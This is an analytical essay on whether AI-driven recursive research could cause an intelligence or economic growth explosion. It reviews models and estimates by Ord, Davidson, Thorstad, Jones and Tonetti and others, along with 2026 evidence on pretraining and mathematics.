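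Ord proves that a process of this kind produces a singularity if and only if the rounds take a finite total time and the improvements add up to more than any finite level. If the length of the rounds shrinks as 1/n, the total time is infinite, so no amount of improvement per round will produce a singularity. If it shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, the total time is finite, and even improvements that get smaller each round can be enough.

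A delay has the same effect in a continuous model. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models software research in which AI labour depends on the software of some months earlier. With illustrative parameters from another 2026 paper, and software efficiency that initially doubles in about four and a half months, efficiency reaches infinity after about 17 months if there is no delay. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of software efficiency eventually doubles every 6.4 months, so a tenfold gain becomes hundredfold after 6.4 months and 10,000-fold after another 6.4.

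Li and colleagues also examined what happens if improvements arrive at random times. In the version without a delay, the randomness makes the date of an explosion uncertain but does not change the threshold for one. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the central 90% range for the singularity runs from about 10 to 32 months, even for someone who knows every parameter exactly.

### How short the rounds could get

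The length of a round varies between parts of AI research. In Ord's examples, a round of improving the software that surrounds a model takes seconds, a round of improving how a model is trained takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fastest loops probably run out of improvements soon if the rest of the system stays the same. Ord thinks each loop has a minimum length that no amount of intelligence could reduce, but this is a judgement, and he has no measurements of the minimum.

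This is a problem for the model of Davidson and colleagues, because its strongest loop is also one of the slowest. Chip research supplies two thirds of the sum when AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere, but new chips affect research only after companies design them, manufacture them and install them in data centres. Over a period too short for that, the relevant threshold is closer to the 40% in the table than to the 13%. Over several decades, the delay matters much less and the 13% threshold becomes relevant again.

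Progress would stay fast even after rounds reached a minimum length. Suppose that in the example of halving rounds, no round can take less than a month. After five doublings in almost four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then doubles every month, or grows 4,096-fold a year, until something else slows it. Ord considers a path of roughly this shape plausible: exponential progress at human speed, a period of acceleration as AI shortens the rounds, exponential progress at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

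The plateau could come early if chips approach the limits of silicon or neural networks approach the limits of their design. AI systems may also lack training data for skills that people rarely write down. Ord also points out that the S in these models measures how much AI labour a given set of chips can supply, so an explosion in S would produce many more researchers of the same ability, not necessarily cleverer ones. The models are therefore conservative in one way, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. But a vast number of researchers might make little progress on problems whose answers nobody can reliably check.

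In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he stressed the word "probably". His mathematical result is much more certain than that opinion. Ruling out a literal infinity should change forecasts less than it might seem, because hardly anyone expected one.

### What a delay does to a growth forecast

The accelerating economy described at the start shows the effect on output most clearly. It grows at 3% at first, and its growth rate doubles whenever output quadruples. Suppose the growth rate instead depends on output five years earlier, because new machines and ideas take that long to have an effect.

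| Year | Growth without delay | Growth with five-year delay | Output with five-year delay (start = 1) | Output at a constant 3% (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 30% | 11% | 24 | 6 |
| 67 | infinite | 17% | 64 | 7.5 |
| 75 | – | 32% | 400 | 9.5 |

The delay removes the singularity and postpones growth of 30% by about 14 years. Even so, a forecast of steady 3% growth is wrong by a factor of about 40 after 75 years. The postponement could make the difference between a normal economy and an explosive one in a forecast to 2050, but it matters much less in a forecast to 2100.

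The six-year simulation needs the same kind of correction, because delays in building chips and factories would probably make it inaccurate well before its singularity date. AI progress could still become dangerously fast. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would compress a decade of AI research into each year.

His analysis also implies that an explosion is harder to recognise from data. If an AI measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, an economist used to the standard equation would infer hyperbolic growth. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would never reach a singularity, though it would rise about 80 million-fold in two years. A finite run of measurements cannot settle which kind of growth is under way, because that depends on whether the rounds keep getting shorter.

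Some AI measures could become infinite without much effect on the economy. One common measure of reliability is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. As the error rate falls to zero, that average goes to infinity, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at a particular set of tasks. Its effect on output would depend on how much of the economy's work those tasks made up and how quickly firms adopted it.

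## How fast research returns diminish, as measured

All the feedback models depend on β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Researchers cannot observe β directly, so they infer it from records of past research effort and the progress that followed.

### The whole economy and chips

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) produced the estimates that many growth models use. They define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. They measure effort as research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, so that better pay for scientists does not count as more research. If 100 researchers once raised output per worker by 2% a year and the same gain now takes 200, research productivity has halved.

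In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while total factor productivity growth has fallen by almost half, so growth per unit of research effort has dropped 41-fold. In the chip industry, the number of transistors on a circuit doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

These falls imply very different values of β. In the formula g = k·R/A^β, where R is research effort and A is technology, research productivity is k/A^β. Each doubling of technology divides research productivity by 2^β, so β is the number of times research productivity has halved divided by the number of times technology has doubled.

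| | Fall in research productivity | Halvings | Doublings of technology | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | 41-fold | 5.4 | 1.7 | about 3 |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 4.2 | 21.5 | 0.2 |

Chip research has to expand by only about 15% to keep growth steady while technology doubles, but research across the economy has to expand more than eightfold.

The economy-wide figure is the less reliable of the two. Much invention in the 1930s happened outside formal laboratories, so research spending probably exaggerates how much effort has grown. If effort had risen only fivefold, β would be about 1.8. Transistor counts measure progress in chips much more cleanly, but they don't measure value. If a chip became twice as useful only after three doublings of the count, β would be 0.6. Neither correction removes the contrast between chips and the economy as a whole.

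### Estimates for software

Studies of software usually report r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the simplest case r equals 1/β, so once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared statistical methods for estimating such returns and applied them to software, including chess engines. Chess engines are convenient to study because a new program can play an old one on the same hardware, which separates the effect of better programming from that of faster chips.

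The table shows estimates that Forethought collected. The last column shows how long a roughly thousandfold improvement would take if AI did all the research and the first doubling took a year. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Type of software | r | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.8 | 25 years |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 8 years |
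| Image recognition | 1.4 | 5 years |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | 2½ years |

All four estimates measure efficiency, or how much less computing power a program needs for the same performance. AI research also produces systems that can do new things, which raises r, while a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. Davidson and his co-author Houlden allowed for both and arrived at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The ten doublings would take two and a half years at the top of that range and about 18,000 years at the bottom.

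The range is so wide partly because the records are short. Suppose that over a decade, the research input to a program and the program's efficiency each double three times, so that r is 1. If the count missed unpaid contributors and input actually doubled four times, r would be 0.75. A modest error in counting people can therefore change whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down.

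The domains are also narrow. A chess engine has one goal and a clear test of success. It is hard to say whether research on general AI is more like improving chess engines or improving problem solvers.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, collected better data on effort from a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, most of it spent on ideas that failed. If that rate held throughout, the total speed-up of about 33 times took some 5,600 hours, or three working years. METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record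 from March 2026. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%, though newer models have since replaced them. The contest has the same weakness as chess, because the target never changes.

### Computing power for experiments

AI research requires chips as well as people, because researchers test many of their ideas by training models. Laboratories have hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which drove progress.

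Suppose the number of researchers and the amount of computing power both double, and software efficiency doubles 1.4 times. The records would look the same whether researchers accounted for 1.2 of those doublings and computing power for 0.2, or researchers for 0.4 and computing power for 1. But if AI then took over the research while computing power stayed fixed, progress would accelerate in the first case and slow down in the second.

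Better software partly relieves the shortage of computing power, because the same chips can then run more experiments of a given size. This helps much less if a useful experiment has to be almost as large as the biggest current models. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined both possibilities in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers can easily make up for a lack of computing power. When they assumed instead that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, extra researchers without extra chips soon added little. The data cover only four companies over ten years, which is too little to show which assumption is right.

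Ho and Whitfill (2025) titled their article on the question *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. An experiment could, for example, give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress. Until someone does this on a useful scale, estimates will rely heavily on judgement. A review by Eth and Davidson, which Forethought cites, allows for limits on experiments and puts r for software between 0.5 and 2.

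### Forethought's probabilities

Forethought puts the chance of sustaining acceleration at 50% for the software loop, 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. It based these figures on judgement rather than a statistical model. The 50% for software reflects an r close to 1.

Forethought starts with an r of about 5 for chip technology. It lowers this to 3 because human thinking supplies perhaps 60% of the inputs to chip research, then doubles it to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models. It then reduces it to 4 because discoveries get harder over time. All these values are well above 1, so the 65% mostly reflects the worry about physical limits.

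The chip-production loop depends on robots that can build chip factories and more robots. Twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones, so r would be at least 1 unless raw materials became much harder to extract. Any improvement in robot design would raise r further.

Forethought raises the probability to 75% if software and chip technology improve together, and to 90% if all three loops operate. The combined figures support acceleration less strongly than they appear to, because the loops could fail for the same reason. For example, all three weaken if extra intelligence adds little to research. The probabilities also leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the chance that progress would accelerate in practice is lower.

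### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the chip figures to argue that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. His target is the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons for doubt:

- Such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
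- Good ideas get harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If engineers speed up nine tenths of an algorithm's running time and cannot change the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster.
- Physical limits are close. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes chips overheat.
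- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad then argues that two well-known defences of the hypothesis do not overcome these doubts. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many people more intelligent than Turing could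 not have designed a computer. Both replies are convincing, and the example cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement.

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) is more precise. He divides design effort by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, to get the speed of improvement. If computing capacity doubled every 18 months with constant effort, as he supposed, recalcitrance must have fallen in proportion to 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. Once the system itself supplies the effort, effort is proportional to I and

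dI/dt = c·I²,

where c is a constant. Intelligence then becomes infinite at a finite date, which is after 18 months in Bostrom's example.

Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, since chip research had to expand 18-fold. He is right, but the correction changes the equation less than he suggests. With β at 0.2, the exponent falls from 2 to 1.8, and any exponent above 1 still gives a singularity. Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per unit, and each additional transistor took far less research than before, even though each doubling of the transistor count took more. Thorstad's conclusion that the corrected history would not support even exponential growth therefore depends on his fifth reason, that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

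The same arithmetic weakens Thorstad's second reason, that even slowly diminishing returns become severe over many rounds of self-improvement. Suppose technology doubles ten times and AI does all the research, so that research effort rises 1,024-fold. With β at 0.2, research productivity falls fourfold over those doublings, and progress becomes 256 times faster. With β at 3, research productivity falls about a billionfold, and progress almost stops. Progress can therefore accelerate despite falling returns if research input grows fast enough to outweigh them.

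His fifth reason is stronger, but part of its evidence comes from scales on which exponential gains look linear. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. They measured performance in chess and Go by Elo rating, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. The choice of scale does not explain the results for weather. The growth models also assume less than Thorstad's opponents do, because they only need more artificial researchers, even if each is no cleverer.

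Thorstad's best arguments are about bottlenecks and physical limits. These make an endless explosion very unlikely, and a limit on chips could stop the strongest research loop early. But even if a bottleneck capped the speed-up of AI research at tenfold, growth could still change greatly. Thorstad sets aside the weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

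### Faster pretraining in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that bear on how quickly AI research is advancing. They cover pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then seven times faster, by 0.156 a year.

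Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in ability. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and models below 0.8 have shown "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a score of about 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old pace and about one year at the new one.

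The acceleration need not mean that AI has started to drive its own progress. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to the same report. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum contributor gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research all at once, which would mean the curve shows a company catching up. The slow early part of the curve also understates OpenAI's progress, which from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The test sample is also small, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement.

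METR researchers noted in December that two broader indices of AI capability, ECI and MCI, had not departed from their trends as the loss data had, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They tentatively attribute this difference to variation in how well models use additional output when working on a problem.

A METR investigation at Anthropic provides more direct evidence of feedback. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. It observed no strong diminishing returns, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding makes it hard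 to maintain that AI cannot speed up AI research, but it does not establish that r is above 1. Even if r were exactly 1, a single doubling of research effort would double the pace at first, and the pace would then fall back unless effort kept rising. Estimating r from the recent acceleration would require knowing how much AI labour, human labour and computing power went into it.

### Mathematics and the rest of research

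Progress in mathematics has been even more abrupt. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in the field. In October, OpenAI had released results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, and only 21% were counterexamples.

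These results show that research can speed up enormously in a field long limited by human effort, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly returns diminish. The model made no reported advance on about 90% of the problems, and the ones it solved were probably easier for it than the rest. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that solving problems on an industrial scale might exhaust the supply of good ones, because mathematicians find new conjectures while struggling with old ones. AI might propose new conjectures too, but the number of problems it has solved does not show how valuable those conjectures would be.

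Mathematics is also unusually easy to automate. A computer can check a proof, and a mathematician needs no laboratory, patients or factory. Defector's article similarly distinguishes mathematics from sciences that rely on experiments. A drug researcher with a thousand promising molecules still has to test which ones work in people. Better theory could reduce the number of trials, but some would still be necessary.

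New theorems don't raise output immediately either. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected people who understood the new ideas to find some eventually. National output statistics show no matching jump so far.

In the model of Davidson and colleagues, if mathematics made up 1% of research outside software and chips, automating all of it would add only 0.005 to the sum that has to exceed 1, compared with about 1 for software research. Faster progress in AI training therefore matters far more to a growth forecast than a famous proof does. The same general AI models can also help in other fields, but how much they speed up research there depends on how much of the work they can do without waiting for physical experiments.

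## What past automation suggests about the limits to growth

Machines have been taking over people's work, including parts of research, for more than a century, yet US output per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti use that history to estimate how much growth automation has caused and how much AI could add. They expect AI to speed up growth gradually, because output will still depend on essential tasks that only people can do.

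### Output as a chain of tasks

In their model, output requires a fixed list of tasks. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Inventions change how firms do a task but don't lengthen the list. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so every task is essential. Tasks that improve slowly are weak links, which limit total output however much the other tasks improve. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces this idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the brittle rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

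If σ is 0.5, machines that became infinitely good at tasks making up a third of costs would raise output by half. Output in this case behaves like the average speed of a journey made in stages, where each group of tasks takes up a share of the travel time equal to its share of costs. If a stage that takes a third of the time became instantaneous, the journey would take two thirds as long and the average speed would rise by half.

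For any σ below 1, output Y raised to the power −(1−σ)/σ is a sum of terms, one for each group of tasks, and each group's share of the sum equals its share of costs, s. Perfecting a group reduces its term to zero and leaves 1 − s of the sum. Solving for Y shows that output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2% of US output, and to all cognitive work, which they put at a third. The table's last column adds a case they leave out.

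| σ | Perfect software | Perfect cognitive work, displaced workers idle | Perfect cognitive work, displaced workers in other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 6.8 times |

The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which in effect leaves the displaced workers idle. Cognitive work earns about half of all wages, so if those workers moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the workforce in those jobs would double, and so would its output once investment had equipped the new workers. Over 20 years, the 19% gain without this movement adds less than one percentage point to annual growth, while the 2.4-fold gain with it adds more than four. The low figures therefore assume that nobody has yet changed jobs, whereas the paper's long-run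 simulations let workers move.

The gains also depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average from a review of many studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Two recent studies found 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits for σ, because firms that face higher wages can also automate more tasks. Spending on computers supports a value below 1. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

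Charles Jones has since published an essay on the same ideas. In one of its examples, AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19%, according to Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. The formula gives the same result when σ is 0.2.

Research also has weak links, the steps that are hard to improve. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Benjamin Jones, who wrote with Charles Jones and Aghion on growth explosions, argues that these steps will limit what AI can add. With σ at 0.5, perfecting steps that make up half of research costs would double research output, and perfecting nine tenths would raise it tenfold. The stock of knowledge would rise by much less, because new ideas get harder to find.

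An economy with weak links is also easier to damage than to improve. With σ at 0.5, doubling the output of tasks with a one-third cost share raises total output by 20%, halving it cuts total output by 25%, and losing those tasks altogether reduces total output to zero. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that AI could therefore do harm before it brings large gains, for instance if someone used it to hack the financial system.

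### How much growth automation has caused

A firm switches a task from people to machines when the costs are equal, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task faster than people would have. Jones and Tonetti therefore divide total factor productivity (TFP) growth into two parts:

TFP growth = b + c·m.

Here b is what growth would be if machines improved no faster than people, m is how much faster machines improve, and c is capital's share of income. For US private business since 1950, they estimate b at −0.1% a year, m at 3.6 points and c at 35%, which gives TFP growth of about 1.2%. Almost all of that growth comes from the machines' faster improvement.

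Because b and m can't be observed directly, Jones and Tonetti start from growth in output per hour. Adjusted for labour's share of income, it was 2.3% a year. Automation contributes to this growth by concentrating the same workers on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, each 1% of the remaining human tasks that machines take over adds 1.43% to adjusted output per hour. Machines took over about 1.7% of those tasks a year, which accounts for 2.4 percentage points of growth and leaves −0.1 for b.

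The calculation assumes that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard. Human walking and vision improved over millions of years of evolution, but there was never any selection for inverting matrices, so the tasks on which people are slow and expensive are often the easiest to automate. The assumption is plausible, and other researchers could test it.

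The automation rate is less well supported. Jones and Tonetti obtained it from Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list essential tasks that people could do in principle and to estimate what fraction of each was automated in different decades. They averaged the answers, giving every task equal weight. For private business, the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They call this step "heroic" and plan to repeat the queries to see how much the answers vary.

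They use these estimates to ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 (or in 1987, for industries with shorter records) while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did.

| Sector | Human tasks automated each year | TFP growth a year | Share of TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 28% |
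| Computers, from 1987 | 4.2% | 12.8% | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 57% |
| Retail, from 1987 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 50% |

If machines had kept improving but stayed confined to the same tasks, TFP in private business would have risen by about 12% between 1950 and 2023 instead of 2.4-fold. The machines would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and the benefit of further improvement would have fallen with it. The losses are smaller in the other industries partly because they had fewer years to build up.

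The 87% figure is sensitive to σ and the automation rate. It falls to 57% with σ at 0.1 and rises to 134% with σ at 0.5, meaning that productivity would have fallen without new automation. If the true automation rate was half the one that ChatGPT reported, machines improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and b accounts for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of growth. Jones and Tonetti give no percentage for that case, but automation could then explain very little. The headline result therefore depends on an AI tool's estimates of how people worked decades ago. The estimate has also changed as the work progressed. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

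The calculation also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if firms could not use them for anything new. Inventors would probably have put their effort elsewhere, so 87% is better read as a measure of how much growth has depended on new uses for machines than as a prediction of how much growth a ban on automation would have prevented.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to simulate future growth. In the model, part of output goes to research, which produces ideas that improve machines faster than they improve people. Firms respond by automating more tasks in both research and production, so output rises and pays for more research. They assume that new ideas get harder to find at the economy-wide rate (β = 3).

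In one scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth in output per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under steady growth. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. If machines eventually take over every task, income becomes infinite just before 2060. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones (2026) revised the computer scenario's growth in 2040 to 13%.

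The computer scenario starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual rate, which brings the explosion forward. In a simplified equation that Jones and Tonetti use to check the timing, an economy that starts at 4.2% growth reaches infinity in 23 years, compared with about 40 in the full model. Starting the same equation at 2% growth extends this to 47 years. The scenario therefore shows how an explosion could unfold once machines are improving that fast, but its dates are not forecasts.

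For each scenario, Jones and Tonetti consider three endings:

- Machines eventually take over every task, and growth explodes.
- People always do the last 3% of tasks. Growth slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve, and almost all income goes to workers.
- Machines get ever closer to doing everything but never finish. The outcome then depends on how strongly automation and research reinforce each other.

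If AI continues past patterns, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. People still do 19% of tasks in private business. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, people's share would fall to about 5% after 75 years and 3% after about 109 years. Until then, whether machines could do those last tasks would make little difference to growth. Growth statistics from the next few decades would therefore be little help in predicting whether growth will eventually explode or fade. In the computer scenario, the paths separate within about 40 years because machines reach the last tasks much sooner.

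The third ending is finely balanced when AI continues past patterns. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between automation and research in one number, and growth explodes if it is above 1. Its value is 0.95. With the population growing by 1% a year, as they assume, long-run growth would be

0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95) = 19% a year,

although the economy would take a very long time to approach it. If the population stopped growing, the same formula gives long-run growth of zero. By their rough approximation for the feedback number, raising the automation rate from 1.7% to just over 1.75% a year would be enough to push it above 1. No estimate based on ChatGPT's answers is that precise, so the model cannot settle what happens in the distant future. Its prediction of slow acceleration over the next few decades is less fragile, provided automation continues at about its past pace.

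### Estimates for the next ten years

Some economists make ten-year forecasts by adding up savings task by task instead of simulating the whole economy. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of tasks in the economy that AI affects by the average saving on those tasks. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same method but interpret the evidence differently.

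| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output from tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays for itself | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs in those tasks | 57% | 57% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The second estimate is almost ten times the first, although no single input differs by much more than a factor of three. The estimates differ most on exposure. The 19.9% comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up considerably, and the 60% from a study of the abilities that jobs require. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel raise it to 50%, assuming that computing costs fall by 22% a year. Using the highest value for every input, they get 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, compared with Acemoglu's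 0.07. An OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points.

Aghion and Bunel also compare AI with earlier technologies. European labour productivity grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s, as electricity spread, than before the First World War. US productivity growth rose by 0.8 percentage points in the decade or so after 1996, thanks to computers. They expect AI to bring a similar boost, which would fade once firms had finished adopting it.

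These estimates are useful for the public finances over a decade, but they are poor evidence against explosive growth. Even if AI affected every task, was always profitable to use and cut labour costs to nothing, the formula would give a gain of 57% over ten years, or less than 5% a year. The formula also leaves out research, as Aghion and Bunel acknowledge. Its estimates of cost savings come from studies published in 2023 of early generative AI tools, such as a chat assistant for customer-service staff. Those tools helped people with parts of their jobs, whereas current AI agents can complete some whole projects by themselves.

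### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model for measuring past automation but doubts that it describes AI. He notes that a growth economist could have written it ten years ago. His objections concern an earlier draft, but the features he criticises remain.

One assumption in the model is that research improves machines across all tasks at once. In practice, companies would direct research at the weak links, because improving those would make the most money. Coey also points out that the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it cannot represent AI improving itself. Davidson and colleagues model AI research separately and find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough.

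He also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment. This would address the main limit on growth, the slow increase in the supply of human labour. But it would also assume much of what is in dispute, because digital workers remove a weak link only if they can do the task involved.

He also suggests that AI could raise growth without robots or digital workers, by making people better at the tasks they keep. The model excludes this effect because a person and a machine never work on the same task in it. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose "via introspection". If AI assistants raised that rate to 2%, growth would be about 1.5 percentage points higher even if automation went no faster. That would be a large change for an official forecast, though still far from explosive growth.

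The elasticity can be challenged in a similar way. Economists estimated it from machines that each did a narrow job in an organisation built around people, but firms can redesign the organisation. Early electric factories kept the layout of water mills, with rows of machines driven by one central shaft. According to Aghion and Bunel, the large gains came in the 1910s, when small motors let managers put each machine where the work required it and build assembly lines. A business designed around AI might similarly need fewer of the tasks that hold AI back today. However, the factory redesign came about thirty years after the invention, which supports Jones and Tonetti on timing.

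The investor Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, mostly accepts the model but disputes the pace of automation. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030. The elasticity between human and machine tasks would then stop mattering, since the remaining weak links would be things like energy. He also notes that the data used to calibrate the model end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect.

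The model makes it possible to compare the two positions. As long as workers' share of income stays roughly constant, growth in output per person is about

0.5% + 1.43 × the percentage of remaining human tasks automated each year.

To produce growth of 30%, machines would have to take over just over a fifth of the remaining tasks every year. The rate in private business since 1950 has been 1.7%, and even in the computer industry it was only 4.2%. If people do 19% of tasks at the start, automating a fifth of the remaining tasks each year would leave them with about 2% after a decade. McCluskey's forecast is consistent with the model, but it requires automation about twelve times as fast as in private business since 1950.

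His main evidence is that AI systems can complete ever longer tasks and keep overtaking people on tests of cognitive work. He argues that the pattern will extend to physical work, because robot software can now learn much as people do and mostly needs more data and computing power. This is the weakest step in his case, because a working program can run on millions of computers within days, while each robot has to be built, maintained and made safe around people. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which were still spreading slowly more than twenty years after the 2005 robot-car race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

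Radiology shows the risk of inferring too much from tests. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and automating one part can raise the value of the rest. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, likewise argues that bottlenecks could make automation good for workers. But the example is weak evidence about a system that could do every part of a job. Jones expects pay to fall in such cases, citing Uber drivers.

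### Work that stays human by choice or by law

People might keep doing some tasks even if machines could do them. Jones and Tonetti mention looking after a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. A robot might beat every human footballer, but spectators could still prefer to watch people. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that are needed for growth, and thinks the others don't matter.

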